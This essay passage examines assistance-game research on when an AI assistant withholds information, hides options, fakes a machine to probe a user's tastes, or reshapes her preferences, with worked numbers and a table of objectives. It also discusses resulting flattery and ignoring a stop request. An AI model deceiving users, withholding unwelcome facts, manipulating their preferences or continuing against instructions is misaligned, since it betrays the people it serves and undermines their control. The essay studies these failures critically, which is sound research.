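**She makes fewer mistakes with less information.** A user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0. The other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. Her chance of choosing correctly follows the same curve σ that the Bradley-Terry model uses, so she is more likely to go wrong when the difference looks small. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she gets

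$$4\,\sigma(4) \approx 3.93$$

With the manual, she gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 7\,\sigma(7) \approx 3.86$$

The manual lets her see when the stakes are low, and she then chooses carelessly. This loss outweighs the slight improvement in her choices when the stakes are high, so the assistant shows her the summary.

In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues measured how many of five products an assistant should hide from a person choosing among them. Each product had one quality that only she could see and another that the assistant could sometimes see. The assistant could hide products but could not describe them. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too much wasted what she knew. An assistant with no information of its own gained nothing by hiding products.

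The researchers avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows the assistant removes incompatible versions of CUDA, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Hiding information can leave her more uncertain, but the probabilities she assigns will still match how often things turn out to be true. The same holds if she knows only how likely each policy is.

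This is a reasonable distinction in a mathematical model, but few users know a chatbot's policy in any detail. If the user believes a fake graphics machine is real and chooses it, the assistant has deliberately given her a false belief. Most people would call that deception, even if it leads to better choices later.

Communication removes some of these reasons to interfere. If the assistant can tell the user which versions of CUDA will work, it can leave the list alone. If the user can also state her preferences, the assistant doesn't need to fake a computer to discover them. The researchers prove that with unlimited messages in both directions, the pair can always achieve the best possible result without interference, and the user can take what she sees at face value. This is encouraging for chatbots, since they and their users already talk to each other.

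But the theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. The researchers expect interference to remain a practical problem even when an assistant can send text messages, because reading takes time and people misunderstand. Asking about every small decision would be tiresome. The theorem also assumes a person who acts optimally, so it doesn't cover the user who makes more mistakes with the full manual. That reason for withholding information is probably the hardest to remove, since chatbots are useful largely because they turn long documents into short answers. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are withholding information and let them override that choice.

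### Which preferences count

All these examples treat the person's preferences as fixed. In the model used by Emmons and colleagues, θ stays the same throughout, and the guarantee proved by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues requires a sequence of preferences that the assistant can't affect. If a machine can change what someone wants, it can satisfy her preferences by changing them.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether someone who prefers A to B could ever have a reason to become someone who prefers B to A. The change would lead her to choose things that are worse by her present standards. Carroll and colleagues cite the book for the warning that a machine built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. This is the same argument as the one about feeds, applied to a machine that isn't built to maximize clicks or thumbs-ups.

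In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the machine had an incentive to convert him whether it counted his ratings at each moment or only his final ones. Carroll and colleagues also examine objectives meant to prevent this. The table shows whose judgement each one uses and one way it fails.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Traps them in a life they come to hate |
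| Natural shift | The person as they would have become without the machine | Gives no credit for growth that needs the machine's help |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the machine may not alter how their preferences develop | Forbids a tutor from making a pupil fond of algebra |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose the version |
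| Unanimous | Every version of the person that could come about | A single objecting version can block any action |

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how the initial objective fails. A man, named Derek by Carroll and colleagues, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He never gets round to it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it. A machine that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it indefinitely, although he would by then rate every further day at −10.

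Here the machine changes Derek's preferences as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, even though its objective ignores all such changes. The natural-shift objective leads to the same result, because without the machine he would have gone on dreaming of being a poet. The privileged objective does too, if the developer decides that the ambitious Derek is the true one.

The unanimous objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy π only if every version θ of the person rates it at least as highly as they would rate the machine doing nothing:

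$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here EU_θ is the total reward that version θ expects. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This guarantees that no version of the person would wish the machine had never existed. But over ten steps in Bob's example, his ordinary self gives 100 points to inaction and −10 to a single conspiracy theory followed by nine steps of inaction, so he vetoes that policy.

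That is the right answer for Bob. But the case of Diana's personal trainer, whose nudges she comes to welcome, has the same mathematical structure. Her tired self vetoes every nudge, so the trainer never says anything. Similarly, in most of the paper's examples, the only policy the constrained objective allows is to do nothing.

Learning more about a person's preferences wouldn't solve this problem. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every version of the person and exactly how its actions would turn one into another. They conclude that the difficulty arises because preferences change, not because the machine is ignorant of them. Under Russell's principles, a machine should be uncertain about a person's preferences and learn them, but the principles don't specify which of her past, present and possible selves it should serve.

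Uncertainty on this last point can even create a reason to change people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that is fairly sure a person's original preferences are the real ones, but allows a small chance that whatever she wants after its intervention is equally real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can help a novelist finish her book, which is worth 10 points to her. Or it can turn her into someone who wants only to chat with it all day. That would be worth 200 points by her new preferences and 4 by her old ones. If the machine gives the new preferences a 5 per cent chance of being the ones that count, changing her is worth

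$$0.05 \times 200 + 0.95 \times 4 = 13.8$$

points, so it changes her. The machine gets to choose which new preferences to create, and it will look for ones that are very easy to satisfy. A developer could set the 5 per cent to zero, so that preferences the machine had created would never count. But then changes that people welcome would never count either.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends and children whose preferences are changing, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which self to serve. Countries hold elections even though voting theorists have proved that no method satisfies every reasonable demand. The researchers also mention that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy for a teacher to change her taste in music but object to an advertiser doing the same. Their model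 can't express this directly, but an assistance game could treat it as one more thing to learn about her. The assistant would have to learn this before influencing her, since she may approve of the influence once it has changed her preferences.

### Which of these would look like flattery

An assistance-game machine with the wrong human model would flatter in the ordinary sense by praising weak business plans, and the usual tests for sycophancy would catch it. To tell it apart from a chatbot trained on approval, researchers could show both that many of the businesses had failed. The assistance-game machine would then have a reason to become more candid, provided its human model let it learn from the failures, but the chatbot would have one only if users also changed their ratings.

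If a machine confuses people's errors with their preferences, flattery is just one possible result. It might take a user's enjoyment of praise as proof that she wants nothing else. It might also treat a grieving man's requests for comfort as a mistake and give him a list of his faults.

Manipulation followed by decoding could begin with a compliment, but the more obvious sign would be disobedience, since the machine does task B when the user has asked it to stop. A test that counts how often a chatbot goes along with its user would give the machine a good score for independence.

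Withholding information counts as flattery when the hidden fact is unwelcome. A chatbot might leave out the worst criticism of a first novel because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that a discouraged writer would abandon a promising book. The writer would see the same encouraging reply that an approval-seeking chatbot would have written. Removing incompatible software from a list is not flattery, and neither is faking a computer to learn someone's tastes, which is a different kind of trick.

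A machine that serves a person's initial preferences would keep agreeing with her original views even after she changed her mind. This might seem like flattery at first, but would later feel more like nagging. If the machine instead counted her satisfaction at each moment, it could change her into someone easier to please, which is the failure Russell feared from recommender systems. With the constrained or unanimous objective, users would be more likely to complain that the machine did very little.
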